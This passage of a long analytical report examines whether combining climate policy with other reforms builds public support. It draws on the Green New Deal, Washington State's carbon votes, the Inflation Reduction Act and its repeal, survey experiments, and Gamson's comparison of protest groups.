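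The resolution had 102 sponsors, all Democrats, and got no further than a subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *US HR109* (2019). In March 2019 the Senate's Republican leadership called a vote on a matching resolution, mainly to embarrass the Democrats. It failed by 57 votes to none. Three Democrats and an independent joined the Republicans, and the other 43 members on the Democratic side voted "present" in protest. The vote is weak evidence of how many senators supported the programme, because those 43 did not have to take a position on it.

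Public opinion had looked much more favourable a few months before. In a December 2018 poll by Yale's climate communication programme, 92% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported the idea, as Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal* reported a year later. But 82% of those polled had never heard of it, and the question described a package of climate and green jobs policies without naming either party. DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* (2019) reported at the time that the researchers expected Republican support to fall once people connected the idea with Democrats.

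*The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal* (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) compared the December poll with another from April 2019. Republicans had become much more familiar with the proposal and much more opposed to it, and opposition was strongest among those who had heard "a lot". *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal* (2019), by the same team, found that support among Democrats stayed high however much they had heard. Republican support fell most with exposure to conservative media, which Courthouse News reported as the "Fox News effect".

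These surveys cannot establish that Fox News changed people's minds, because Republicans who watch it often may already have been more likely to dislike the programme. They also do not isolate the effect of breadth. The December question came two months before the resolution and covered climate and jobs, so the 64% of Republicans who expressed support had not endorsed guaranteed housing. Their support may have fallen because they learned of the extra demands, learned who was proposing them, or heard false claims about the programme, such as that it would ban hamburgers. McConnell, who studies rural opinion on combined climate policies, notes early evidence that the programme's name had become a partisan cue.

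The cap-and-trade bill included no housing or health care, yet Republican senators abandoned it within about a year. This rough comparison suggests that a climate policy with Democratic sponsors could become partisan without extra demands, so breadth explains at most part of what happened to the Green New Deal.

### Two votes in Washington State

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Washington State, where voters rejected two different carbon charges in two years. Yoram Bauman co-chaired the campaign for the first, Initiative 732, which would have taxed carbon dioxide and used the money to cut other state taxes. Spokane Public Radio's *Voters Render Split Decisions on Washington Ballot Measures* (2016) explains that this "revenue neutral" design was meant to broaden support.

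Many groups on the left opposed the initiative. An alliance of environmental, labour and minority groups had been working on its own carbon charge, which would have paid for clean energy jobs and projects in communities of colour. Its members told Inside Climate News (*Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax*) that they had sought a compromise but that Bauman's group had insisted on tax cuts. *Carbon tax initiative fails in Washington state* (Heisman, 2016) quotes a letter in which supporters defended the initiative's simplicity, arguing that "complex problems are best solved one step at a time".

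After the defeat, the alliance put its own plan to voters in 2018. Initiative 1631 would have charged a similar price but spent the money on clean energy and other projects, including the relocation of tribal communities threatened by rising seas. It won a slightly larger share of the vote but still lost clearly.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per tonne of carbon dioxide | $15 in 2017 and $25 in 2018, then rising gradually to $100 | $15 in 2020, rising by $2 a year |
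| Use of the money | Cuts in other state taxes | Clean energy and other projects, some for affected communities |
| Justice and labour groups | Many opposed it | Helped to write it and campaigned for it |
| Vote in favour | 40.75% | 43.44% |
| Vote against | 59.25% | 56.56% |

Time's *A Carbon Tax Proposal Failed This Week* attributes the defeat of Washington's 2016 measure in large part to the lack of progressive support. But the measure lost by about 574,000 votes (Washington Secretary of State, *November 8, 2016 General Election Results*, 2016), so nearly one in six no voters would have had to switch for it to pass. Jill Mangaliman, who led one of the groups that opposed it, told Seattle Weekly that the opposition campaign might have been decisive but that this was uncertain. Two years later, those groups campaigned for a carbon charge, and its share of the vote was 2.7 points higher than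 the 2016 measure's, which had fallen more than nine points short of a majority.

Opponents of the 2018 measure also had about twice as much money as its supporters. Audubon's *People Power vs. Corporate Funds Tested Washington Carbon Fee Vote* reports about $15 million for the measure, over half from individual donors, and $31.2 million against it, nearly all from 29 companies and organisations. Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018) reports that the opposition spent more than any previous campaign against an initiative in the state. Opponents warned of higher costs for households. The Chronicle's *Pricing Fossil-Fuel Pollution in Washington Faces Uncertain Future After Second Election Failure* cites an estimate that a family with two cars in the Seattle suburb of Bellevue would have paid more than $240 in 2020.

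The 2.7-point gain could therefore understate what the wider coalition achieved. The gain could also overstate the coalition's effect, because 2018 was a good year for Democrats nationally and the second charge rose more slowly than the first. Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass* (2018) offers a simpler explanation for both results, that Washington's voters reject most initiatives that impose a tax or fee.

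Both votes were on packages, so they do not really compare a narrow proposal with a broad one either. The first combined a carbon charge with tax cuts, which might appeal to conservatives, and the second combined one with public spending that progressives wanted. Time judged that the features of the second measure that won over progressives put other people off, which would explain why such a different package did only a little better. It is hard to see how any vote could test a carbon charge on its own, since a government has to do something with the money it collects.

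Washington got a carbon market anyway, because the legislature passed one in 2021 without a public vote. In 2024 opponents put its repeal on the ballot, and voters kept the law. GeekWire reports that 500 organisations campaigned to save it, including Microsoft, labour groups, 17 tribal nations and the oil company bp, which had been among the biggest donors against the 2018 fee. By then the law was raising money that many of these organisations wanted the state to keep spending.

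### Passing the Inflation Reduction Act

Democrats tried a broad programme again in 2021, when they controlled Congress and the presidency. Their Build Back Better bill combined climate spending with child care, paid leave and housing. The House passed it that November, but it died in the Senate when Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, refused to vote for it.

The following summer, Manchin agreed to a smaller package, the Inflation Reduction Act, which combined tax credits for clean energy with lower drug prices, health insurance subsidies and a minimum tax on large companies. The Senate passed it on the vice-president's casting vote. The House then approved it by 220 votes to 207 on party lines (Fram 2022, *House approves Inflation Reduction Act*).

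Democrats combined these subjects partly because of Senate procedure. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but the bill can contain only taxes and spending, and the majority seldom gets more than one or two chances a year to pass one. To pass a climate law without Republican votes, Democrats had to put it in the same bill as their other budget priorities. The rules also favour subsidies over emissions limits, so the Act paid companies to build clean energy rather than charging them for pollution.

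The Act's success is good evidence that a package can pass where a climate bill alone had failed, but weaker evidence that breadth helps in general. Build Back Better was broader and did not pass. Manchin's objection shows that legislators, like voters, can reject a package because they dislike parts of it, and Democrats won his vote by removing parts. Unlike the cap-and-trade bill, the Act offered benefits without visibly raising energy prices, and this may have mattered more than how many subjects it covered.

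### The repeal of 2025

The Act was meant to create its own supporters. Factories and wind farms would bring jobs to Republican areas, and the people there would stop their representatives from repealing the subsidies. The first half of the plan worked. Republican districts were due to get 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs, according to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to the Speaker asking him to spare the energy credits (Brookings, *What will happen to the Inflation Reduction Act under a Republican trifecta*). *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 who might oppose full repeal.

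Congress still repealed much of it in July 2025, through President Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. CSIS judges that for wind and solar power the repeal was in effect complete. Of the 20 districts that stood to gain most from the earlier Act's manufacturing credit, 17 had Republican representatives, and The Spokesman-Review reports that all 17 voted for Trump's bill. The House had passed a first version of the bill in May by 215 votes to 214, so one more member defending the credits could have stopped it.

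These members were also voting on a package. Buddy Carter of Georgia had seven projects with 4,462 jobs in his district. He told reporters that the bill would "unlock President Trump's full domestic agenda" and mentioned border security and wages, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. He and a few colleagues might have joined the Democrats to save the energy credits in a separate vote. That is uncertain, because signing a letter is much less risky for a politician than defying a president of the same party. But because the credits were part of a larger bill, these members could give them up for things they wanted more.

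Bundling the climate measures with other policies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act gave them no lasting protection from later cuts. Republicans mostly left alone another part of the Act, Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices. A later Congress can repeal some parts of a package and keep others, so each part needs its own supporters.

### Why the benefits did not protect the law

Few voters defended the climate subsidies. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 Americans in 2024 and calculated how far each lived from new clean energy projects. They compared people within the same state, allowing for differences such as income and party. Those who lived nearest were about six points more likely to have noticed a project, but no more likely to hold President Biden responsible for it. The surveys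 were large enough to rule out an effect of more than about seven points. According to DeSmith's summary, *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*, 49% overall thought their governor was responsible for such projects and 41% thought Biden was.

The researchers also collected public statements about 327 factory projects. Governors commented on more of the projects than the Biden administration did, and companies spread the credit widely. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Biden's officials mentioned a 2021 infrastructure law, which had Republican support, more often than the Inflation Reduction Act. The researchers suspect officials feared turning projects in Republican areas into a partisan issue. The Green New Deal's history suggests this fear was reasonable, but voters who don't know where a benefit came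 from have no reason to defend the law behind it. In an interview with Heatmap, Gazmararian discussed this trade-off between claiming credit and making a policy last.

The survey question asked who was responsible for investments "in your state", which probably made respondents more likely to name governors. But election results support the same conclusion. A preprint, *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), compares counties that received investment because of the Act with similar counties that did not, and finds no consistent reward or punishment for either party in 2024. Avoiding punishment was an achievement, since earlier studies had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms.

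For the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd looked for the reasons through interviews in Calhoun County, Michigan, and Hardin County, Kentucky, where Ford was building battery plants. The Kentucky plant was to provide 5,000 jobs, one for every 22 residents. Local leaders welcomed the plants but credited the states, which had paid for land and infrastructure. They also assumed that the money was safe and that Ford had invested too much to pull out. Only the leaders of the construction and electrical unions clearly saw what federal policy had contributed.

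Opponents of the plants were better placed to act than the future factory workers, most of whom had not been hired yet and many of whom did not live nearby. Residents worried about the site and the environment already lived there and could vote. In Marshall Township, Michigan, three candidates who campaigned against the plant unseated the incumbents in 2024. In Kentucky, no local official had a say over the site, so opponents had nobody to vote out.

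One study, *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026), did find that the Act increased support for renewable energy policy. It compares areas with many fossil fuel jobs whose unemployment was at or above the national average, which qualified them for larger tax credits, with similar areas whose unemployment was lower. Support for state renewable energy requirements rose by five points more where the credits were larger. Among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party, it rose by 10.5 points from about 50%. Construction wages also rose by 7% in the areas with larger credits.

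Balkir's result is compatible with the others, because people can come to like wind farms without knowing which law funded them. The new support did not extend to limits on carbon emissions or stricter rules on air and water, so a local benefit from one climate policy did not make people support climate policy in general. It also need not have affected how anyone voted in a national election, where clean energy competes with many other issues.

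Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* puts more of the blame on the climate movement. It argues that the subsidies provoked nothing like the Tea Party, but that climate groups then pushed Democrats to add regulation instead of keeping to investment. This is a plausible account of how extra demands could undermine a popular policy, but it is hard to test because Republicans might have repealed the subsidies to pay for tax cuts whatever climate groups had done.

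The repeal has begun to affect what companies build. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) reports that researchers expect clean energy additions to fall back to the level they had forecast before the Act. Gazmararian and colleagues suggest that cancelled projects may mobilise people more than new ones did. In December 2025 Ford said it would shift both battery plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many workers in Kentucky.

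## Does combining climate policy with other reforms raise public support?

Serious experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether combining climate policy with other reforms raises public support. Referendums and votes in Congress can't isolate the effect of breadth, because people vote on a whole package with its own sponsors, opponents and timing. Survey researchers can write the packages themselves and change one part at a time. Researchers who did this in 2019 found that social and economic reforms made climate policy more popular. Another team used a different design in 2021 and found that additions to climate policy either made no difference or reduced support.

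### What a conjoint experiment measures

In a conjoint experiment, each participant sees two policy packages side by side and chooses one. A computer picks every feature of each package, such as the cost to households, at random from a list of options. Because chance decides which packages include a housing programme, packages with and without one are alike on average in every other way. If people choose the packages with housing more often, the housing programme must be the reason. The average marginal component effect is the difference between how often people choose packages with the programme and how often they choose packages without it.

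In this invented example, each package either includes affordable housing or does not, and adds either $10 or $55 a month to household energy bills. The table shows how often people chose each kind of package when it appeared.

| | Adds $10 a month | Adds $55 a month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With affordable housing | 72% | 43% | 57.5% |
| Without affordable housing | 52% | 33% | 42.5% |
| Average | 62% | 38% | 50% |

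Adding housing to a package raises support by 15 points on average, from 42.5 to 57.5. It adds 20 points to a cheap package but only 10 to an expensive one. The higher cost lowers support by 24 points.

People have to choose one package from each pair, even if they like or dislike both, so packages are always chosen 50% of the time on average. An effect of 15 points therefore doesn't mean that another 15% of the public would support the policy.

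The estimate also depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose that 40 people in 100 care most about housing and always choose the package that includes it. The other 60 mildly dislike the housing programme but care more about cost, so they choose the cheaper package, or the one without housing if the costs are equal. Among pairs in which only one package includes housing, suppose the costs are equal in half and the package with housing is cheaper in a quarter. The 60 choose housing only in that quarter, so it wins 40 + 15 = 55% of the choices. A researcher would correctly report that housing makes a package more likely to win, yet 60 of the 100 would vote against it if it were the only difference between two bills.

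### The 2019 experiment

*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) reports two conjoint experiments on 2,476 Americans, run in June and July 2019, a few months after the Green New Deal resolution. In each experiment, participants saw three pairs of policy packages and chose one package from each pair. In the first experiment, the packages varied in their social programme, economic programme, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and political sponsors.

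All the social and economic programmes made a package more popular overall. The figures below are relative to packages with no programme of that kind or, for cost, to packages with the lowest cost.

| Feature of the package | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 points |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
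| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Government spending of $250 billion a year, against $100 billion | −4 |
| Government spending of $500 billion a year, against $100 billion | −9 |
| Household energy costs up $35 a month, against $10 | −12 |
| Household energy costs up $55 a month, against $10 | −21 |

Democrats liked nearly all the additions. Health insurance and free college put Republicans off, but housing and the minimum wage made no clear difference to them, and there was no strong evidence that the economic programmes did either. Republicans also preferred bills with sponsors from both parties to bills with only Democratic sponsors, while Democrats had no preference. Health insurance and free college raised support more among Black and Hispanic respondents than among white ones. This matters because the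 strategy's advocates hoped to reach people who don't think of themselves as environmentalists.

Household costs had the largest effect in the experiment, and it was similar in both parties. A $35 rise in monthly bills cancelled out the gain from a job guarantee. Because the researchers stated the costs to keep people from guessing at them, the gains apply only when costs stay the same. A respondent could see a job guarantee in a package costing $100 billion a year, though a real one would probably cost far more. If the guarantee raised spending to $500 billion, the 12-point gain would shrink to about three points.

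The second experiment varied the climate measures. Requiring clean electricity raised support by 10 or 11 points, whichever technologies the requirement allowed. Closing coal plants by 2030 raised support by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans. Eliminating petrol cars lowered support in both parties. A programme containing only climate policy can therefore divide people, and some of the climate measures divided them more than affordable housing did.

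Bergquist and colleagues also looked at how a government uses the revenue from a carbon tax, the issue that had split Washington State's campaigners. Including the tax raised support by 4 to 6 points, but the use of the revenue made no significant difference. They found no evidence that Republicans would prefer a tax whose revenue the government returned to the public.

The Rockefeller Family Fund, which also supports environmental campaigns, paid for the survey with an institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The fund's sympathies are a reason to check the results, which other researchers can do because the team published its data and code.

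### The 2021 experiment

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, surveyed 2,521 American adults, half liberals and half conservatives, in August and September 2021. One hypothesis they registered in advance was that adding a policy that appealed to a particular group would raise overall support for the climate policy. The results contradicted it, which makes it less likely that the researchers searched the data for a pattern they wanted.

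The researchers randomly divided people into five groups. One group rated four climate policies on their own: a carbon tax with the money returned in monthly cheques, research funding, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a national requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. The other four groups rated the same policies, each paired with one extra measure: a social justice measure, economic redistribution, infrastructure spending, or a pause on new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). People answered on a four-point scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

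Pairing the climate policies with social justice lowered average support by 0.05, and pairing them with the pause on regulation lowered it by 0.08. Redistribution and infrastructure made no significant difference. Each step on the scale is a third of a point, so a fall of 0.05 is equivalent to about 15 people in every 100 moving one step towards opposition, and a fall of 0.08 is equivalent to about 24 doing so.

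| Version that people rated | Change in overall support | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy alone | | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| With social justice | −0.05 | 0.725 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With redistribution | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| With infrastructure | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| With a pause on EPA rules | −0.08 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The columns for liberals and conservatives leave out people who called themselves only "somewhat" liberal or conservative. Each cell has between 99 and 134 people, so small differences between cells mean little. The gap narrowed with the pause on regulation, and this was the only change clearly larger than chance would produce, though the widening with social justice came close.

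Pairing climate policy with a pause on EPA rules halved the gap in support between liberals and conservatives, but only because liberals liked the package less. Conservatives' support hardly changed. Adding social justice measures lowered support among conservatives without raising it among liberals. People in the middle liked climate policy less when it was paired with either measure. Even "somewhat conservative" people liked it less with the pause on EPA rules, which was meant to appeal to the right.

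Leaf Van Boven, one of the researchers, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* that people oppose policies they dislike more strongly than they support policies they like. If so, voters are more likely to reject a package for one bad part than to accept it for one good part, and adding a divisive demand is riskier than its own poll numbers suggest. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers never asked the same people what they thought of the extra measures alone. A liberal might instead have read the pause on EPA rules as a sign that the climate policy was not serious.

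### Why the two experiments disagree

Marshall's survey asked people to rate policies, while Bergquist's asked them to choose between packages. Someone who would "slightly support" a carbon tax with or without a job guarantee would give both the same rating in Marshall's survey but choose the one with the guarantee in Bergquist's. Someone who strongly opposes both must still choose one in Bergquist's survey, and may pick the one with the guarantee. Choosing between packages can therefore reveal preferences that are too weak to change a rating. Both findings about economic programmes could be right if many people liked the additions a little but few changed their minds about climate policy because of them.

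The studies also used different comparisons. Marshall and colleagues compared each package with a climate policy alone. Bergquist and colleagues compared packages that had a social programme with packages that did not, but three-quarters of the latter should still have had an economic programme. There were five social options and four economic ones, counting "none" in each case, so only about one package in twenty had neither, and people were mostly choosing between different broad programmes.

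Another difference is that Bergquist and colleagues told people what each package would cost, while Marshall and colleagues left out costs and party sponsors to concentrate on content. People who read about a carbon tax combined with national health insurance and see no price may assume that taxes will go up, which would hide any support for the insurance. Their reaction may also be closer to how people respond to a proposal they hear about on the news.

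The two experiments disagree partly because they tested different measures. The additions that lost support in 2021 were not in the 2019 experiment. The social justice measures were commissions to monitor how policies affect marginalised groups, or a rule giving at least a quarter of new infrastructure contracts to businesses owned by women or minorities. Matt Burgess, another of Marshall's co-authors, told UC Santa Barbara that the average American is economically liberal and socially conservative, which would explain why redistribution did better than either social justice or deregulation. Both experiments tested redistribution, and Marshall and colleagues found liberals slightly more favourable and conservatives slightly less so, but neither change was significant. Their margin of error allows a gain or loss of about 0.04, so they cannot exclude a modest benefit.

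The surveys were also two years apart. In 2019 a Republican was president and the Green New Deal was an idea without a budget. By the late summer of 2021 Democrats were trying to pass Build Back Better, and people may have seen any mix of climate and social policy as part of Joe Biden's programme. Nobody can separate the effect of the date from the effects of the design, because no team ran both designs at the same time.

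Which experiment is more useful depends on the decision. A campaign writing a ballot measure needs to know whether people will vote for it, and a rating of one proposal comes closer to measuring that. A party that has already decided to propose a large climate programme can learn more about what to include from a conjoint experiment. For a movement considering whether to add a demand to a single-issue campaign, the 2021 design is more useful because it includes the single issue as one of the options.

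### Can popular measures carry unpopular ones?

Adding demands can also mean attaching a popular measure to an unpopular one on the same subject. *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) describes a study in which 9,115 people in Germany and the United States judged measures to cut meat eating or the use of fossil-fuelled cars. The measures were subsidies for low-emission alternatives, stricter standards for producers, higher taxes, and restrictions such as keeping cars out of city centres on certain days. Everyone first compared proposals with one measure each. A random subset of about 3,000 then compared packages that combined all four kinds.

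A high tax made a package 8.9 points less likely to be chosen in Germany and 18.2 points less likely in the United States. Strong subsidies made it 14.1 points more likely in Germany and 7.8 points more likely in the United States. In Germany, a high fuel tax without measures to soften it would win 30% of choices. The same tax would win 59% in a package that also had generous support for cleaner transport and tough standards for car makers, but no limits on driving in cities.

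The 59% is the share of contests that the package won against other packages, not the share of Germans who would accept a high fuel tax. The tax still reduced support, since a package with the same subsidies and no tax would have done better. Campaigners who think emissions won't fall without the tax therefore have good reason to add the subsidies, but those who only want the subsidies have no reason to add the tax.

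Taxes also mattered less in a package than alone. In the United States, a high tax reduced support by 27.2 points when it was the only measure and by 18.2 when it was one of four. People may have given each measure less attention when there were more to read. But some of this drop would happen even with perfect attention, because the choice between two packages also depends on the other three measures. Fesenfeld found that unpopular measures lost less of their effect than popular ones, so he advises politicians to emphasise the benefits.

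People also rated packages as slightly more restrictive than single measures, by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale in Germany and 0.16 in the United States. Respondents in Germany rated packages as slightly more effective, too. The results support compensating people for the costs of climate policy, but they don't show that a climate campaign should take up housing or health care, because every measure in the experiment dealt with food or transport emissions.

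### A European test during the energy crisis

The most recent large experiment of this kind is *What kind of energy transition?* (Natili, Pellegata and Visconti, 2026), which surveyed 11,020 people in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Poland and the United Kingdom. The survey ran in the first nine days of December 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed energy prices to record levels. Respondents chose between packages that each combined an energy strategy, a way to compensate people for its effects and a way to pay for it.

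People chose packages with investment in renewable energy 54% of the time and packages that kept relying on fossil fuels 46% of the time. The funding source had a larger effect. Packages funded by a wealth tax were chosen 59% of the time, compared with 43% for those funded by cuts to social spending. The most popular packages, chosen 63% or 64% of the time, combined renewable energy and a wealth tax with help for affected workers or poor households. Packages that combined renewable energy with support for companies and cuts to social spending were chosen only 40% of the time.

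Natili and colleagues conclude that social compensation raises support for renewable energy. Their design can't fully establish this, because every package included some kind of compensation, even if it was for companies. The comparison that Marshall and colleagues made is therefore missing here too. Natili and colleagues do show that people prefer help for workers and poor households to help for companies, and that this preference is stronger when the package also invests in renewables. However, the introduction told respondents that climate policies were needed and that governments should protect jobs and incomes, which may have encouraged them to choose packages that did both.

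Compensation raised support least among the people it was meant to help. Respondents who thought they might lose their jobs because of environmental policy did not become more supportive of renewable energy when the package included help for affected workers, but professionals and people in jobs such as teaching and social work did. Factory workers became slightly more supportive of renewables when the package gave cash to poor households, but not when it offered help to workers who lost out. This may be because people who expect to lose their jobs don't trust a government's promise to look after them.

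Political views made a similar difference. Compensation attracted people on the left, who already favoured renewable energy, but did not sway people on the right. This resembles the 2019 American result, in which Democrats liked the additions more and most of the additions did not put Republicans off. An addition of this kind can make a movement's sympathisers more enthusiastic, but it does not win over its opponents.

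### Does it help to describe climate policy as racial justice?

A campaign can broaden the argument for a proposal without changing the proposal itself, which sociologists call frame extension. Yale political scientists Micah English and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Racial equality frames and public policy support* (2021). According to History News Network's *Does Racial Justice Depend on Avoiding White Backlash?*, a lot of earlier research had found that support for universal programmes fell when campaigners stressed the benefits to minorities. English and Kalla asked whether this still held after the Black Lives Matter protests had changed the views of many white Democrats.

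English and Kalla gave people arguments based on class, race or both for six policies that do not mention race, including the Green New Deal, a $15 minimum wage and Medicare for All. The class argument raised support by 2.1 points, according to a passage of the preprint quoted on the blog Jabberwocking. The arguments based on race, or on both, had no detectable effect. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* calls the racial arguments "mildly counterproductive", which is stronger than what English and Kalla wrote. It also reports that Black respondents found the racial arguments more convincing than white or Hispanic respondents did, but found the class arguments even more convincing than the racial ones.

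The two-point effect is small and came from one exposure to a short message. The study tested wording, so it doesn't show whether a policy that actually reduces racial inequality would lose support. Marshall and colleagues tested such policies, which did lose support, mostly among conservatives.

Another experiment found the reverse for a different kind of policy. *Race and class based messaging and anti carceral policy support* tested messages on 2,320 randomly sampled voters in Los Angeles County, and those that discussed both race and class worked best. The policies aimed to reduce the use of prison and policing, where race is already part of the argument, while a minimum wage has no obvious connection to race. The county is also much more diverse and more Democratic than the country as a whole. The two results are compatible if people accept a wider message when they can see how it relates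 to the policy, as Gerhards and Rucht had suggested about the West German protest campaigns.

### What the surveys leave out

Respondents in these experiments read a short, neutral description of each package and hear no arguments against it. Fesenfeld points out that journalists, politicians and interest groups would pick out particular measures rather than discuss the whole package. Opponents will choose the part that is easiest to attack, and a longer list of demands gives them more to choose from. A measure that lowers support only slightly on average in a survey could do much more harm after millions of dollars of advertising. A single demand can also lose support this way, as in the California freeze vote, where support fell from about 70% in polls to 52% at the ballot box.

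Party leaders' opinions are also missing from these experiments or reduced to one line. Marshall and colleagues deliberately removed them, and Bergquist and colleagues gave only the sponsors' party. Neither experiment could have predicted how far Republican support for the Green New Deal fell within months. The messenger matters even without a party label. *Whose policy is it anyway?* (Diamond and Zhao, 2021) surveyed 2,145 people, varying the argument for clean energy policy and the group making it. Arguments about jobs worked best when they came from business or environmental groups, and messages that persuaded one party's supporters did not put off the other's. This suggests that a movement could gain from new allies who argue for its existing demand, without adding anything to it.

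The surveys don't measure whether a supporter would campaign for a package or soon forget about it. Bergquist and colleagues describe bundling as an attempt to build a mass movement, in contrast to the deals between elites that failed in 2010. Slow Boring's article, which is critical of racial framing, quotes an activist who said such framing helps build enthusiasm among other activists. A policy entrepreneur also said it had helped an idea gain ground with Black members of Congress. These are anecdotes, but they concern forms of support that rating scales don't measure.

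Public support for a policy package also differs from support in the legislature. Marshall and colleagues note that politicians keep combining policies despite the risk to public support, and suggest that they often do so to win over particular legislators. The Inflation Reduction Act included provisions for oil and gas producers to win the votes of moderate Democrats such as Joe Manchin. Liberals in the 2021 survey disliked a much vaguer concession to the other side, so they would probably have disliked this one too, but the Act could not have passed the Senate without Manchin's vote.

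## Do single-issue groups do better than groups with many issues?

Surveys can measure what voters think of a package, but a movement also needs organisations that recruit people, raise money and last long enough to win something. Historians and journalists wrote about the freeze campaign and the Sierra Club because both grew so large, so neither is a good guide to what usually happens. *Movement Emergence and Success* calls this problem "selection on the dependent variable". Researchers who study only major movements miss the groups that did the same things and failed. Sociologists have tried to avoid this by comparing dozens or hundreds of groups, some with one issue and some with several.

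### Gamson's 53 groups

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known comparison in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He compiled a list of American protest groups from works of history and randomly sampled 53 that had campaigned between 1800 and 1945. Obscure groups were as likely to be chosen as famous ones, as long as a historian had mentioned them. Many of the 53 were trade unions.

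Gamson measured success in two ways, according to Giugni's (1994) review, *The outcomes of social movements*. One was whether opponents came to accept the group as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. The other was whether those people gained new advantages during the campaign or in its aftermath. Together the two measures give four possible outcomes, and Gamson's groups divided as follows.

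| | People gained new advantages | People gained none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents did not accept it | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

In preemption, the authorities give people some of what they wanted but refuse to deal with the group that asked for it. The freeze campaign had faded by the time of the later arms cuts, so it would be an example if it contributed to them. In co-optation, the authorities deal with the group but don't give people what they wanted. This makes acceptance a doubtful measure of success for anyone who cares mainly about policy. Goldstone (2004) points out that Gamson would count a movement as partly successful even if it achieved none of its explicit policy goals.

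The definition of success matters a great deal when some groups have more demands than others. Suppose a group has an independent 30% chance of winning each demand. With three demands, it has a 66% chance of winning at least one, but less than a 3% chance of winning all three. Counting any gain as success will therefore tend to make groups with many issues look better, and requiring complete success will tend to make them look worse. Gamson's test of new advantages did not require a group to win everything, so it should not have put groups with several issues at a disadvantage.

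Gamson found that groups with demands on a single issue succeeded more often than groups with demands on several. Groups also did better if they offered benefits that only members could get, if they were centralised and bureaucratic, if they avoided factional splits, and if they were willing to use violence.

### Narrow aims and modest aims

Gamson examined his groups' characteristics one at a time, which can mislead when several occur together. For example, some groups wanted to remove their opponents from power, which he called a displacement goal, and those groups may well have had many issues too.

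In an invented example, 10 of 50 single-issue groups and 30 of 50 multi-issue groups want to displace their opponents. Groups with that goal succeed 10% of the time and groups without it 60% of the time, however many issues they have. As a result, 25 of the single-issue groups succeed, compared with 15 of the multi-issue groups, only because fewer single-issue groups want to displace their opponents.

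Gamson had published his complete data, so other sociologists could check whether something like this had happened. Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed many characteristics together. According to Giugni, they found that the absence of a displacement goal was most strongly related to success, followed in order by the number of alliances, the absence of factional splits, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions. Frey and colleagues (1992) looked only at new advantages and also found that displacement goals and factional splits were the factors that mattered. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) did not single out the number of issues either, but concluded that a group's beliefs and goals affected its success more than outside support or circumstances did.

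These results are stronger evidence for modest demands than for having a single issue. The reanalyses suggest that a union with three aims, such as higher pay, shorter hours and safer machines, has a better chance of success than a group whose only aim is to overthrow the government. The freeze campaign had one issue but a very ambitious demand. Steedly and Foley also ranked alliances above limited goals, which supports adding allies while keeping demands modest.

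Factional splits could be one reason why groups with many issues do worse, since their members have more to disagree about, but narrow groups can split too. The Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against nuclear power, fell apart because it was too decentralised to manage disagreements among its members, according to research that Kretschmer cites. Gamson found that centralised groups were best at avoiding splits. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. These problems are different from having many issues, although both may become more likely as a group adds issues.

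### Goldstone's criticism

In 1980, Jack Goldstone made the most serious challenge to Gamson's results. He reanalysed the data and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded. He argued that broad national crises mattered far more.

If every group had a 5% chance of winning each year, whatever it did, 40% would have won after ten years and 79% after thirty. A researcher who compared the winners with the losers might notice that the winners had more members or fewer issues, but the difference would be due to chance or to how long the groups had lasted. In Goldstone's account, however, the chance rises sharply in a crisis.

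The large number of unions in the sample makes this more plausible. In 1935, during the Depression, Congress gave American workers a legal right to organise. Several unions that won recognition soon afterwards may have done so because of that law, so it would be a mistake to count each one as separate evidence for its own strategy. Zelditch, another critic, made the general point that one group's success may depend on what happens to others in the sample.

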